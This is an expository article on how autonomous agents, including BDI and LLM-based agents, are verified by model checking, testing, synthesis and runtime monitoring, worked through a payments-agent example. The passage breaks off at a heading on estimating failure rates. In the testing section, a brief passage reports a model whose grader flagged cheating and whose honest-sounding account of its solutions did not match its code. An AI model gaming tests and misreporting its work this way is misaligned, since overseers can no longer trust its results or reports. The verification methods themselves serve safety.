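# Model checking, testing, synthesis and runtime verification as ways to verify autonomous agents

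## What there is to verify in an autonomous agent

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses its own actions based on what it observes. Verifying an agent means checking whether it follows stated rules, such as never making a payment without approval. There are four main methods. Model checking examines every behaviour of a mathematical description of the agent. Testing checks a sample of the agent's behaviour. Synthesis builds an agent from the rules so that it follows them by design. Runtime verification monitors the agent while it works and reports when it breaks a rule. Computer scientists developed these methods for hardware, communication protocols and conventional software, and now apply them to aircraft, robots and agents built on large language models (LLMs).

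With conventional software, engineers mostly care what a program does and when it does it. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) argues that a system which makes its own decisions also raises the question of why it chose one action over another. How well anyone can answer that depends a good deal on how the agent works inside.

### Kinds of agent

Some programmed agents represent their reasons for acting explicitly. A BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) agent lists what it believes to be true, what it wants in the long term and what it has currently decided to do. Fisher and Dennis's lecture slides, *Verifiable Autonomy*, give the example of an unmanned aircraft whose agent believes that it is waiting at the runway, desires to avoid near-misses, and may form the intention to turn right because something is approaching head-on. A programmer wrote all of the agent's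 plans, 36 in the basic version, so a verifier can check what the agent believed when it turned as well as whether it turned.

A robot usually has an agent of this sort, or some other decision-maker, above a layer of continuous control software and the hardware. For example, an autopilot flies the aircraft once the agent has picked a destination. Fisher, Dennis and Webster apply logic only to the top layer, where the choices are discrete. The agent usually receives an alert that a sensor value has crossed a threshold rather than the exact value. They leave the control layer to mathematical analysis and simulation, and the hardware to physical tests. They can then show that the agent never chooses an option it *believes* to be unsafe, which is weaker than showing that it never causes harm.

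In an LLM agent, a language model chooses the actions, which are usually calls to software tools. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model, a set of tools and an environment, such as a database, that the tools read and change. One of its examples is an airline agent that looks up a reservation, checks that the passenger has not yet flown any part of it, and cancels it. An LLM agent has no list of plans for a verifier to read, so the verifier has only the sequence of calls to examine.

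### Executions and models

Such a sequence is an *execution*, the states and events that an agent and its environment go through, in order. Much of the literature calls it a run, a path or a trace. For the airline agent, each event is a tool call with its arguments and result.

The mathematics is simplest if executions never end. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats every execution as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops. Work on LLM agents sometimes uses finite sequences instead, which suit a task that finishes. For example, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions. "Eventually" then means "before the task is over", which is much easier to check than it is for an agent that runs indefinitely.

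A *model* is a simplified mathematical description of the agent and its environment, usually a finite set of states with transitions between them. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) starts with a model of a traffic light that has two states, red and green, and one action that switches between them. This model has exactly one execution, whereas models of agents have many because several transitions can leave the same state, and the environment often determines which one occurs.

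In a small example model, a payments agent stays in the state Idle until a payment request arrives, then waits for an approver. If the approver agrees, the agent pays. If the approver misses the deadline, the agent should reject the request, but a defect sometimes makes it pay anyway.

| State | Event | Next state | Controlled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | request | Waiting | environment |
| Waiting | wait | Waiting | environment |
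| Waiting | approve | Approved | environment |
| Waiting | timeout | TimedOut | environment |
| Approved | pay | Idle | agent |
| TimedOut | reject | Idle | agent |
| TimedOut | pay (the defect) | Idle | agent |

The approver times out on 1 request in 100. After a timeout, the agent pays without approval 1 time in 10, so 1 request in 1,000 (1/100 × 1/10) ends in an unapproved payment. The table can't include these rates because a plain transition system only specifies which events are possible in each state. Richer models, such as Markov decision processes, attach probabilities to the transitions. The table has only seven rows, but it generates infinitely many executions, too many to list, because the approver can keep the agent waiting for any number of steps and every finished request leads back to Idle.

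### Rules, and a language for them

A *rule* is a property that executions must satisfy. Alpern and Schneider make this exact by identifying a property with a set of executions, the ones that have it. A program satisfies the property when every execution it can produce belongs to the set. The payments agent has two rules:

- **S:** after a request, the agent does not pay unless approval comes first.
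- **L:** every request eventually leads to a payment or a rejection.

The rules alone do not determine what a verifier can conclude, because what happens also depends on the agent's surroundings. An *environment assumption* is a statement about those surroundings on which a guarantee depends, for instance that the approver will eventually respond. The rules and the assumptions together make up the *specification*.

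English is too loose for a tool to check, so verifiers translate rules into a formal language, most often a temporal logic. Dantas and colleagues found one behind 13 of their 38 studies, more than any other formal basis. The standard choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for specifying programs in 1977. An LTL formula starts from propositions that are true or false at each step of an execution; in the payments example, "pay" is true at exactly those steps where a payment happens. It joins them with the usual connectives (¬ for "not", ∨ for "or", → for "implies") and with operators about time:

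- □p, "always p": p holds at this step and every later one.
- ◇p, "eventually p": p holds at this step or some later one.
- ○p, "next p": p holds at the following step.
- p U q, "p until q": q holds at some step from now on, and p holds at every step before it.

Ordinary "until" thus includes a promise that q will come. The *weak until*, written W, drops the promise. The web page *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* defines p W q as □p ∨ (p U q): either p holds forever, or it holds until q does. With that operator the two rules become

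S: □(request → (¬pay W approve))

L: □(request → ◇(pay ∨ reject))

Small changes to S would make it a different rule. Shortened to ¬pay W approve, it would forbid payment only until the first approval, so the agent could pay out on every later request without approval. The □ and the arrow renew the ban with each request. Replacing W with U would require every request to be approved eventually, so an agent that correctly rejects every request would break the rule if its approver never approved anything.

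Both rules follow common patterns. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources and found that 511 (92%) fitted a handful of patterns. L follows the most common one, "response" (245 cases), where one event must always lead to another. S follows a rarer pattern where, after one event, another must not happen until a third does.

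Plain LTL cannot express some requirements. Two of the airline rules that He and colleagues formalise are that every cancellation must follow a check on the same reservation and that a refund amount must derive from data in an earlier lookup. Propositions that are only true or false cannot match one call's arguments against another's when the possible values are unlimited, so He and colleagues use a first-order logic, which can refer to individual calls and compare them. The payments agent avoids the problem by handling one request at a time. For BDI agents, Fisher and Dennis instead add operators for belief, goal and intention to LTL. They can then state that an aircraft which believes it is changing heading near an aerodrome, with no instruction to the contrary, does not believe it is turning right.

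### Safety rules and liveness rules

S is a *safety rule*, which means that something bad, here an unapproved payment, must never happen. L is a *liveness rule*, which means that something good, here an answer, must eventually happen. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of each from aircraft control. The safety rule is that the system must never be in take-off and landing mode at the same time, and the liveness rule is that it must eventually reach cruise altitude.

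"Good" and "bad" are not mathematical terms, and Alpern and Schneider replaced them with a question about finite beginnings. Let P be a property, σ an infinite execution, σᵢ its first i states, α any finite sequence of states and β any infinite one. Then:

- P is a safety property if, whenever σ lies outside P, there is some i such that σᵢβ lies outside P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if for every α there is some β such that αβ lies in P.

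A violation of a safety rule happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. Once the agent has paid without approval, it has broken S whatever it does next. A liveness rule, however, can still be satisfied after any finite sequence of steps. If the payments agent has waited ten thousand steps for its approver, it can still satisfy L by rejecting the request at the next step and answering promptly from then on. A customer may not accept such a long wait, so the usual remedy is a deadline. "Pay or reject within 20 steps" is a safety rule, because a twenty-first step without an answer violates it permanently.

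A method that observes only finite stretches of behaviour can detect a breach of a safety rule as it happens, but it can never detect a breach of a liveness rule. A safety proof typically uses invariance, showing that something is true at the start and that every step preserves it, whereas a liveness proof needs a quantity that keeps decreasing and cannot decrease forever.

Many rules combine safety and liveness. Strong until is the standard example, since p U q requires p to hold until q does (safety) and q to hold eventually (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a verifier can always split a mixed rule and check the two parts by different methods. Writing S with weak until keeps it purely a safety rule.

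### Four relations between executions and a rule

Let E(A) be the set of executions that agent A can produce in its environment, and R the set of executions that satisfy the rule. The agent keeps the rule exactly when E(A) ⊆ R. Model checking, testing, synthesis and runtime verification each address this condition differently.

*Model checking* replaces the agent with a model M and decides whether E(M) ⊆ R. Fisher and Dennis also give the equivalent condition that the tools check, which is that no execution of the model breaks the rule. If one does, the tool returns it as a *counterexample*. Their list of "verification varieties" includes both model checking and proof, in which the verifier describes the system with a logical formula and derives the rule from it.

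*Testing* takes a finite number of executions σ₁, …, σₙ from the real agent and checks whether each lies in R. It does not examine the rest of E(A).

*Runtime verification* checks whether a single execution σ, the one now happening, is in R. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) identifies this as the "word problem" of formal language theory, which is often easier than the containment problem behind model checking. A *monitor*, a program that reads the execution event by event, gives the verdict. At any point the monitor has read only the beginning of σ, so the verdict may have to be "inconclusive". Runtime verification in the strict sense does not change the execution; blocking or replacing an action is called *enforcement*.

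In *synthesis*, R is given and the task is to construct an agent A such that E(A) ⊆ R whatever the environment does within the assumptions. If such an agent exists, the specification is *realizable*. Fisher and Dennis reasonably leave synthesis off their list, since the varieties they list are ways of checking a system that somebody has already designed.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues do include it, and their four-way division is used here, except that their category of design-time verification covers theorem proving as well as model checking. They rank the approaches from most to least exhaustive: synthesis, design-time verification, runtime monitoring, testing. Approaches later in this order need less computation and can handle larger, more realistic systems. Ranking monitoring above testing makes sense because a monitor can stay in place for an agent's whole working life, even though it judges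 only one execution and a test suite may hold thousands. Leucker and Schallhart accordingly describe monitoring as a kind of "testing forever".

### The model and the system

Testing and runtime verification examine the agent itself, while model checking examines the model M. Synthesis also relies on M to represent the environment. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues say plainly that provable guarantees apply to the model and not to the actual system.

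A result about M carries over to A if E(A) ⊆ E(M), meaning that the model includes every execution the agent can produce. Extra executions in the model can lead to counterexamples that would never occur in the agent, but only missing executions can hide a violation. A model of the payments agent based on its design document would omit the last row of the table, because that row is a defect the document would not include. Any conclusion from that model would describe an agent without the defect and might not hold for the one in service.

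One way to narrow the gap is to check the program itself instead of a separate model of it. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes *program model checking*, in which the tool checks the rule against all actual executions of the code. This is feasible for Java because a modified virtual machine can steer the program through its possible executions. Many BDI languages run on Java. The environment, however, is still a model. Fisher, Dennis and Webster hold that no model of the real world can be exact, which is one reason they verify the agent's choices and not their effects.

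Nobody has an equivalent of the modified virtual machine for LLM agents, so researchers check something simpler in place of the language model. AgentVerify, a system in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, treats the language model as an oracle that might choose any of its options at any step. This can include executions the real agent would never produce, and so cause false alarms. In the approach of He and colleagues, the language model writes out a plan, which is checked before the agent calls any tool. The plan is precise and has a finite number of states. The language model may depart from the plan when carrying it out, so they also check each tool call against the rules before it runs.

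## How model checking examines every execution of a model

A model checker has to decide whether E(M) ⊆ R. Both sets are usually infinite, so it cannot check the executions one at a time. It can still decide the question because the model has finitely many states. The payments agent has only four states, so every execution keeps returning to states it has already visited, and a search that covers all the states and transitions covers all the executions.

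### The automata-based algorithm

The standard method for LTL rules dates from the mid-1980s, when Moshe Vardi and Pierre Wolper reduced the problem to a search through a graph. It has four steps:

1. Negate the rule and translate the negation into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads an execution event by event. This automaton accepts exactly the executions that break the rule.
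2. Combine the automaton with the model. Each state of the combination, the *product*, pairs a state of the model with a state of the automaton, and both change together at each event.
3. Search the product for an execution that the automaton accepts.
4. If there is one, return it as a counterexample. If there is none, the rule holds for every execution of the model.

The automaton is usually a *Büchi automaton*, which accepts an execution if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Acceptance cannot depend on a final state because executions never end.

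The negation of rule S is ◇(request ∧ (¬approve U (pay ∧ ¬approve))), which means that at some point a request arrives and a payment follows with no approval in between. An automaton for this formula needs three states.

| Automaton state | On request | On approve | On pay | On any other event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (start) | Open | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| Open | Open | Clear | Broken | Open |
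| Broken (accepting) | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

The product starts in (Idle, Clear), and a request leads to (Waiting, Open). An approval then leads to (Approved, Clear), where a payment does not violate the property. A timeout instead leads to (TimedOut, Open), and from there the defective transition leads to (Idle, Broken). The automaton never leaves Broken, so it accepts every continuation, and the checker returns the counterexample *request, timeout, pay*.

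The search reaches nine of the 12 possible pairs. If a programmer removes the defect, it reaches only five, and none of them contains Broken. This proves that the repaired model satisfies S, however many requests arrive and however long the approver takes. The defect appears in only 1 request in 1,000, but this doesn't affect the result because the search follows every transition in the model regardless of its probability.

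Rule L needs a different automaton. Its negation, ◇(request ∧ □¬(pay ∨ reject)), describes a request that nobody ever answers. No finite beginning of an execution shows which request that will be, so at every request the automaton can either stay in its start state or move to an accepting state, Unanswered, which has no transition for a payment or a rejection. The product includes both options. In (Waiting, Unanswered), the event "wait" leads back to the same pair, so the checker returns the endless execution *request, wait, wait, wait, …*

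If a finite model violates a liveness rule, it has a counterexample consisting of a finite beginning followed by a repeating loop. This is because an accepted execution exists exactly when some accepting state can be reached from the start and then again from itself. SPIN, a widely used model checker that Gerard Holzmann developed at Bell Labs, finds such loops with two nested searches. The outer search looks for accepting states, and the inner one looks for a path from each of them back to itself.

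Whether the endless wait matters depends on the approver. A verifier can add the assumption that every wait ends, □(request → ◇(approve ∨ timeout)), which a reliable deadline timer would justify, and search for an execution that satisfies the assumption but breaks L. Waiting was the only accepting loop, so there is no such execution and L holds. L holds despite the defect because an unapproved payment still answers the request, so someone who checked only L would pass the faulty agent.

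### What the search costs

The search takes time proportional to the size of the product, which is at most the size of the model times the size of the automaton. The time therefore grows linearly with the size of the model, but it can grow exponentially with the length of the rule. This is because each automaton state records which parts of the rule still have to come true, and a rule of length n can require about 2ⁿ states. In 1985 Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved that LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input.

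The automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the rule, but this is seldom a problem in practice because most rules are short. S needs three automaton states and L needs two. Verifiers also check rules separately, so ten rules with three states each require ten small searches instead of one search using a combined automaton that could have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states.

The size of the model is a much bigger problem. Suppose a company has several payments agents working side by side under a shared spending limit. Each has four states, so n agents have 4ⁿ combined states: 16 for two agents, about a million for ten and about 1.1 trillion for twenty. A checker that explores a million states per second needs about a second for ten agents, 13 days for twenty and over 36,000 years for thirty. Adding a counter for the money spent, from 0 to 1,000, multiplies the number of states, and so the time,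 by 1,001. The algorithm's running time is still linear in the size of the model, but the model grows exponentially with the number of components, which is known as *state explosion*. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes model checking as automatic and relatively easy to use, but cautions that verifiers must write the model and choose the rules carefully to avoid state explosion.

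### Ways to reduce the search

*Partial-order reduction* skips some orderings of independent steps, because their order often doesn't matter. If ten idle agents each receive a request, the requests can arrive in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, passing through 1,024 combined states, but every order ends in the same state. A checker can follow only one of them, which has 11 states. This works only for rules that have the same result for every order, so tools usually exclude the "next" operator. It also helps little when the components constantly affect one another, for example by spending from the same budget.

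*Symbolic search* handles sets of states instead of single states. A formula such as "agent 1 is waiting" describes a quarter of all the combinations in a few symbols, and the checker computes the successors of the whole set at once. In 1990, Ken McMillan, Edmund Clarke and their colleagues represented such formulas as compact graphs, called binary decision diagrams, and checked models with more than 10²⁰ states. The size of a diagram is hard to predict. It can depend heavily on the order of the variables, and some functions, such as multiplication, have no small diagram in any order.

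*Bounded search* looks only for counterexamples of up to k steps. The checker translates "there is a violation within k steps" into a large logical formula and passes it to a solver. For the payments agent, the search finds nothing at k = 2 and finds the unapproved payment at k = 3. This is often the quickest way to find a defect, but finding no counterexample doesn't rule out a longer one unless k is large enough to cover every reachable state. For S and the repaired payments agent, k = 4 is enough. For a large model, a sufficient bound may be unknown or too large to use.

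*Abstraction* merges states that differ only in details the rule shouldn't depend on. Merging can add executions that the original model lacks, and these can produce false counterexamples. Suppose a verifier merges Approved and TimedOut into one state, Decided. Both payment and rejection are possible in Decided, so the checker would report *request, timeout, pay* even though the repaired agent can't execute that sequence. The verifier then has to recognise the false alarm and split the state again, which some tools do automatically.

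With several agents, a verifier can also check each one alone and combine the results by logical proof. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* describes a rescue team in which one robot finds trapped people and another lifts the rubble. The checker showed that if the lifting robot receives a message that the searcher has found someone, it will eventually believe that the person is free. This result assumes that whenever the robot intends to free someone, it will eventually believe the rubble is clear. To draw conclusions about the team, the verifier must add statements about communication between the robots, which need separate justification. Checking the robots separately avoids searching every combination of their states, but the proof has more premises.

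### Adding probabilities

The searches described so far show only whether a model satisfies a property. The faulty payments agent fails this check, and it would still fail if the defect appeared once in a billion requests. Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a violation is.

The simplest probabilistic model is a *Markov chain*, where each state has fixed probabilities for its next transition. Let x be the probability, starting from a given state, that the current request ends in an unapproved payment, and let w be the chance that a step in Waiting leads to more waiting. Then:

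x(TimedOut) = 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10

x(Waiting) = w × x(Waiting) + (1 − w) × (99/100 × 0 + 1/100 × x(TimedOut))

For any w below 1, the second equation gives x(Waiting) = 1/1,000. A checker sets up one such equation per state and solves them together.

The probability that the agent breaks S grows with the number of requests it handles. The chance of at least one unapproved payment in 1,000 requests is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and an agent that works forever will break S with probability 1. L holds with probability 1 because the endless wait now has probability zero. L needs no separate assumption because a stronger one is already built into the model, that the wait has the same chance of ending at every step.

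Often nobody knows some of the probabilities. A *Markov decision process* allows a state to offer several actions, each with its own probabilities, and leaves open how the choice between them is made. The checker then computes the highest and lowest probability over all possible ways of choosing. For the highest, the equation at each state s is

x(s) = maxₐ Σₜ P(s, a, t) × x(t)

where P(s, a, t) is the probability that action a leads from s to t. If the verifier treats the decision after a timeout as an open choice between paying and rejecting, the highest value of x(TimedOut) is 1 and that of x(Waiting) is 1/100. At most 1 request in 100 can end in an unapproved payment, whatever the agent does after a timeout. This is ten times the actual rate, but it relies only on knowing how often the approver times out.

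In *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, on a simple aircraft controller that must turn right whenever another aircraft approaches head-on. The controller always obeyed this rule when its sensor was perfect, but on only 87% of executions when the sensor detected 95% of approaching aircraft. The figure is probably lower than 95% because an execution can contain several encounters and a single miss breaks the rule. Such figures matter to regulators because a single failure that could be catastrophic must not occur more than about once in a billion flying hours, and a yes-or-no answer can't show whether an aircraft meets that limit.

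Calculated probabilities are only as accurate as the rates in the model. *Statistical model checking* estimates the probabilities from sampled executions instead, so it is a form of testing.

### Checking the program of a BDI agent

Program model checking searches the code itself. The main tool for doing this with BDI agents is Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), an extension of a Java checker from NASA's Ames Research Center. A programmer writes the agent in a BDI language such as Gwendolen, and an interpreter written in Java executes it on a modified virtual machine. The virtual machine saves its state wherever the program could continue in more than one way, follows one continuation to the end, then returns and follows the others. It also branches at random choices in the Java code, so a verifier can represent an unpredictable sensor by a random value, and AJPF tries every value.

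Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, define the operators that AJPF adds to LTL:

- **B** f: f follows from the agent's beliefs.
- **G** f: f is one of the agent's goals.
- **I** f: f is a goal, and the agent has selected a plan to achieve it.
- **A** f: the last action that changed the environment was f, and this agent took it.
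- **P** f: f is true in the agent's environment.

For example, a rule for a search robot is □(**B** can_leave → (**B** found ∨ **B** area_empty)), which means that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. AJPF checks this for every combination of sensor inputs. The robot might still miss someone under the rubble, so a claim about the actual area requires the assumption that its sensors work.

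Dennis and colleagues chose this approach over *hybrid automata*, which describe decisions and physical motion in one model by attaching equations of motion to each state. Hybrid automata can support claims about the aircraft or robot as a whole. But the possible motion in one state depends on values carried over from the previous state, so a checker often has to treat the entire system as one unit. Complicated decisions add many more states, and only restricted kinds of hybrid automaton have a checking algorithm that is guaranteed to finish.

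In the most detailed example of AJPF's use, Webster and colleagues' PRISM study also checked an uncrewed aircraft against three of Britain's Rules of the Air with SPIN and AJPF. The aircraft must turn right to avoid a head-on collision, turn left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and not taxi without clearance. The last rule is written as □(**B** taxiing → **B** taxiClearanceGiven). Checking the simple models in SPIN and PRISM took milliseconds per rule, whereas checking the 36-plan BDI agent took minutes or hours. The researchers then deliberately removed the priority of collision avoidance over navigation, and AJPF detected the resulting error, in which the agent would start to turn right to avoid an aircraft and then turn left to follow its route.

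A larger version of the agent contained a defect that nobody had planted. Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, wrote 23 properties based on the Rules of the Air and on interviews about good airmanship. One requires the agent to eventually delete any belief about its fuel level. Otherwise it might believe two different fuel levels at once and approve a route it lacks the fuel to fly. AJPF found a violation in 5 minutes 41 seconds. The agent received fuel readings at three points in its mission but deleted them at only two. After the researchers added the missing deletion, AJPF proved the property in just under two hours. Simulated flights had missed the defect because the aircraft always had plenty of fuel.

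Proving the property took about 20 times as long as finding the violation, because a checker can stop at the first counterexample but must search the whole state space to show that there are none. The completed search covered only 365 distinct states but took around 20 seconds for each. It was slow because it involved executing the agent's interpreter, some 1.7 billion instructions in all, so a BDI program can be slow to check even when its state space is tiny. The developers had kept the state space small by designing the agent to request information from its subsystems one at a time, so that messages cannot arrive in every possible order.

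The rule to stay 500 feet from other aircraft required a more detailed environment, because an alert that an aircraft is approaching does not give its distance. Webster and colleagues modelled the position and heading of two aircraft on a head-on course and used AJPF to check sensor ranges from 5,096 to 6,096 metres in one-metre steps. The rule held at every range. At the maximum range, the closest approach was 1,129 feet in the model but 820 feet in a flight simulator. Adding a realistic turning rate reduced the model's figure to 929 feet, and the rule still held. However, the more detailed environment contains only one scenario, while the simpler one, in which an alert can be on or off at any moment, exposes the agent to every pattern of alerts.

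### What can be checked in an LLM agent

A language model has no plans for a checker to search, and the probabilities of its choices change with every prompt. One solution is to treat each of its decisions as a free choice among the available actions. *TraceFix* (2026) does this for groups of LLM agents that coordinate by exchanging messages and locking shared resources. A protocol written in PlusCal, a language for describing algorithms, lists the steps that each agent can take. Where a language model makes a decision, such as whether to approve work or ask for revisions, the protocol has an "either/or" statement. A checker called TLC then explores both branches with every possible ordering of the other agents' steps, so a proof covers even choices that the language model would almost never make.

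The drawback of such a proof is that it ignores the language model's good judgement. If an LLM took over the payments agent's decisions and could call the payment tool after a timeout, the checker would return *request, timeout, pay* no matter how reliably the LLM rejected such requests. To prove S, a developer would have to make the tool unavailable until an approval arrives. The guarantee would then come from the ordinary code that controls access to the tool, so it would hold for any language model the company used.

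Many LLM agents already have a fixed structure that a checker can use. Developers often build them with frameworks such as LangGraph or CrewAI, which represent the work as a graph whose steps are calls to a language model, tool calls, routing decisions and human reviews. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts this graph automatically from four frameworks. A hand-written SPIN model of one of the paper's examples, an email agent with eight steps, takes about 60 lines.

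Agentproof runs six structural checks for faults such as dead ends, unreachable exits and missing human reviews. For example, to find out whether an agent can reach a sensitive tool without a review, it deletes all the review steps and tests whether the tool is still reachable. Agentproof also checks rules about order. It translates each rule into an automaton and searches the product of the automaton and the graph, much like the algorithm above. It accepts only simple safety rules, in seven forms, so it needs to search only for a reachable violation state and not for loops.

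The authors tested it on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 steps, which they had written themselves to include typical mistakes. It found structural defects in 5 workflows and found that 10 had no human review, though some of those 10 arguably didn't need one. The authors also wrote 15 rules about order, and no product had more than 24 states. One violation, a missing review after an agent drafted an email, had not appeared in any of the ten random executions of that workflow. The structural checks took about 0.1 seconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 steps. These results show that the method is fast and can find known types of mistake, but not how common such mistakes are in real agents.

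Agentproof could miss both problems in the payments agent. If waiting for the approver counts as the human review step, the faulty execution would pass the review check, because it goes through that step before the timeout. The check establishes only that the agent consulted a human, not that the human agreed. The endless wait would pass too. Agentproof's version of "a request leads to an answer" fails only if a second request arrives before the first gets its answer, and the payments agent never takes a second request while it is waiting. The check for steps with no route to an exit wouldn't catch the wait either, because a route exists even if the agent never takes it.

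Xavier and colleagues describe further limits. In LangGraph, the tool recognises a human review by the word "human" in the step's name, so it misses reviews with other names. It also follows every route in the graph, including those the routing conditions rule out, and the authors did not measure how many false alarms this causes. The analysis does not cover what the language model writes, and a result no longer applies if the agent changes its own graph while working.

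Many LLM agents have no fixed graph and decide each step as they go. A checker can still examine a written plan, as in the approach of He and colleagues, but a plan in ordinary language must first be translated into a model. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-5 translated the plans and a model checker then checked whether each one met its specification. The verdicts had an F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) of 96.3%, but the study did not verify that the translated models meant the same as the plans. Their survey also found that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a realistic software engineering task may take hundreds.

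## What testing can show from a sample of executions

A test of an agent consists of an input, an execution and a check. To test the payments agent, an engineer might send it a request while a scripted approver stays silent, let the agent run, and check whether it pays without approval. The three-state automaton for rule S can do this check. Engineers can test rule L only after adding a deadline, because every test has to stop.

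Testing doesn't need a model of the agent, so any test that includes a timeout can reveal the payments agent's defect, regardless of what the design document left out. But a finite sample leaves out most of the executions the agent can produce.

Checking whether an execution was correct can be the hardest part of testing to get right. In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) note that an agent can achieve its goal and still behave incorrectly, as when a traffic controller turns every light at a junction green. For LLM agents, a second language model often reads the execution and judges it, and its mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose this judge catches every unapproved payment but also flags 1% of correct executions. In 100,000 tests of the payments agent, it would flag about 100 real violations and 999 correct executions, and a person would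 have to read all the flagged executions to find the true failure rate.

Human readers make mistakes too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) tested a model from Anthropic and at first mistook an automatic grader's reports of cheating for bugs in the grader. The model's account of its solutions had sounded honest but did not match what the code did.

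Testers choose inputs either to exercise every distinct behaviour at least once or to estimate how often the agent fails. Unusual cases make up a far larger share of a test set designed for coverage than of real use, so the agent's failure rate on that set is not the rate a customer would see.

### Covering every behaviour

The strictest standard of coverage requires a test for every possible execution. Winikoff and Cranefield calculated how many tests this would take for a BDI agent. Such an agent has several plans for each goal. To get home, for instance, it could catch a train, cycle or take a bus. Each plan consists of actions and smaller goals, which have plans of their own, and together these goals and plans form a *goal-plan tree*.

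Suppose every goal has j plans, every plan above the bottom layer has k sub-goals, and the tree has d layers of goals. The agent needs only one plan to achieve a goal, so the options add up. It needs all of a plan's sub-goals, so their options multiply. If nothing goes wrong, the number of successful executions is

j^((kᵈ − 1)/(k − 1))

An agent with two plans per goal, two sub-goals per plan and three layers has 2⁷ = 128 successful executions. Actions can also fail, which adds 614 unsuccessful executions. A tester could easily cover all 742.

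However, a BDI agent doesn't normally give up when a plan fails. It tries another plan for the same goal. Consider a goal with two plans of one action each, a and b. Without retries there are four executions, because the agent picks a or b and the action works or fails. With retries there are six: a works, b works, a fails and b works, b fails and a works, and both fail in either order. In general, if each plan has s successful and f failed executions, then the goal has

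- Σᵢ fⁱ⁻¹ × s × j!/(j − i)! successful executions, where i runs from 1 to j and each term counts the cases in which i − 1 plans fail before one works;
- j! × fʲ failed executions, in which the agent tries every plan in some order and none works.

The number of executions in each layer feeds into the count for the layer above in the same way, so the six executions become 2,946 with two layers and about 25 trillion with three. The three-layer agent has only 42 plans, but covering all its executions at a thousand tests per second would take nearly 780 years.

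*How Testable are BDI Agents?* (Winikoff, 2016) repeated the analysis for *branch coverage*, a weaker standard which requires the tests together to follow every branch of the program at least once. The number of tests required ranged from 78 to 4,767. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) raised this range to between 141 and 10,777, which is still feasible.

| Plans per goal | Sub-goals per plan | Layers of goals | Plans in total | Executions without retries | Executions with retries | Tests to cover every branch |
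|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 42 | 742 | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 141 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 273 | 7.9 million | 3.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 6,391 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 518 | 7.6 trillion | 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 1,585 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 471 | 52 billion | 1.1 × 10¹⁸⁵ | 10,777 |

Retries make little difference to branch coverage, because a test has to follow each branch only once, whatever happened earlier in the execution. But an agent's plan that works as a first attempt may fail after an abandoned plan has already moved a robot or spent money. Winikoff and Cranefield give this as their reason for counting whole executions, and Winikoff accepts that branch coverage is usually considered a minimum even for ordinary software. Measured by branch coverage, BDI agents were harder to test than conventional programs of the same size in three of the four cases, assuming that 1% of the conventional program's statements handle exceptions.

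The enormous counts weight every execution equally, however unlikely it is. In one of Winikoff and Cranefield's examples, each action fails 5% of the time and the tree has four layers, with three plans per goal and three sub-goals per plan. The agent fails at its main goal 98% of the time without retries and 0.86% of the time with them. Retries therefore make the agent dependable, but they also make it impossible to test exhaustively. Ignoring the least likely executions doesn't reduce the number enough. The 273-plan agent still has about 10⁴⁸ successful executions in which at most a tenth of the actions fail.

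Branch coverage can also miss a defect in a very small agent. Two tests cover all six of the payments agent's intended transitions: *request, wait, approve, pay* and *request, timeout, reject*. The second test could reveal the defect, but the agent correctly rejects the request nine times out of ten. In those runs, the tester covers all six transitions without seeing the defect.

Passing some test suites proves that a program is correct. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) describes "complete" suites, which every correct program passes and every faulty program fails. The paper's example is a controller for a driverless freight train. The controller reads positions and speeds, which can take infinitely many values, but its only outputs are to brake, coast or accelerate. The tester groups the inputs into classes that the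 controller should treat alike, reduces the model to a finite-state machine, generates a complete suite for that machine, and picks actual values from each class.

The guarantee depends on assumptions about the program, in particular a limit on how many states it has. Engineers can check these assumptions if they have the source code. With standard constructions, each extra state the program might have multiplies the number of tests by roughly the number of input classes, so Eder and colleagues propose complete suites only for individual software modules and test the whole train with selected scenarios.

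A complete suite also requires that repeating a test gives the same result, or that the tester repeats it often enough to see every possible result. The payments agent's defect is random, and so are most LLM agents' choices, because a language model usually samples its output from a probability distribution. The tester needs statistics to decide how many repetitions are enough.

### Estimating how often an agent fails

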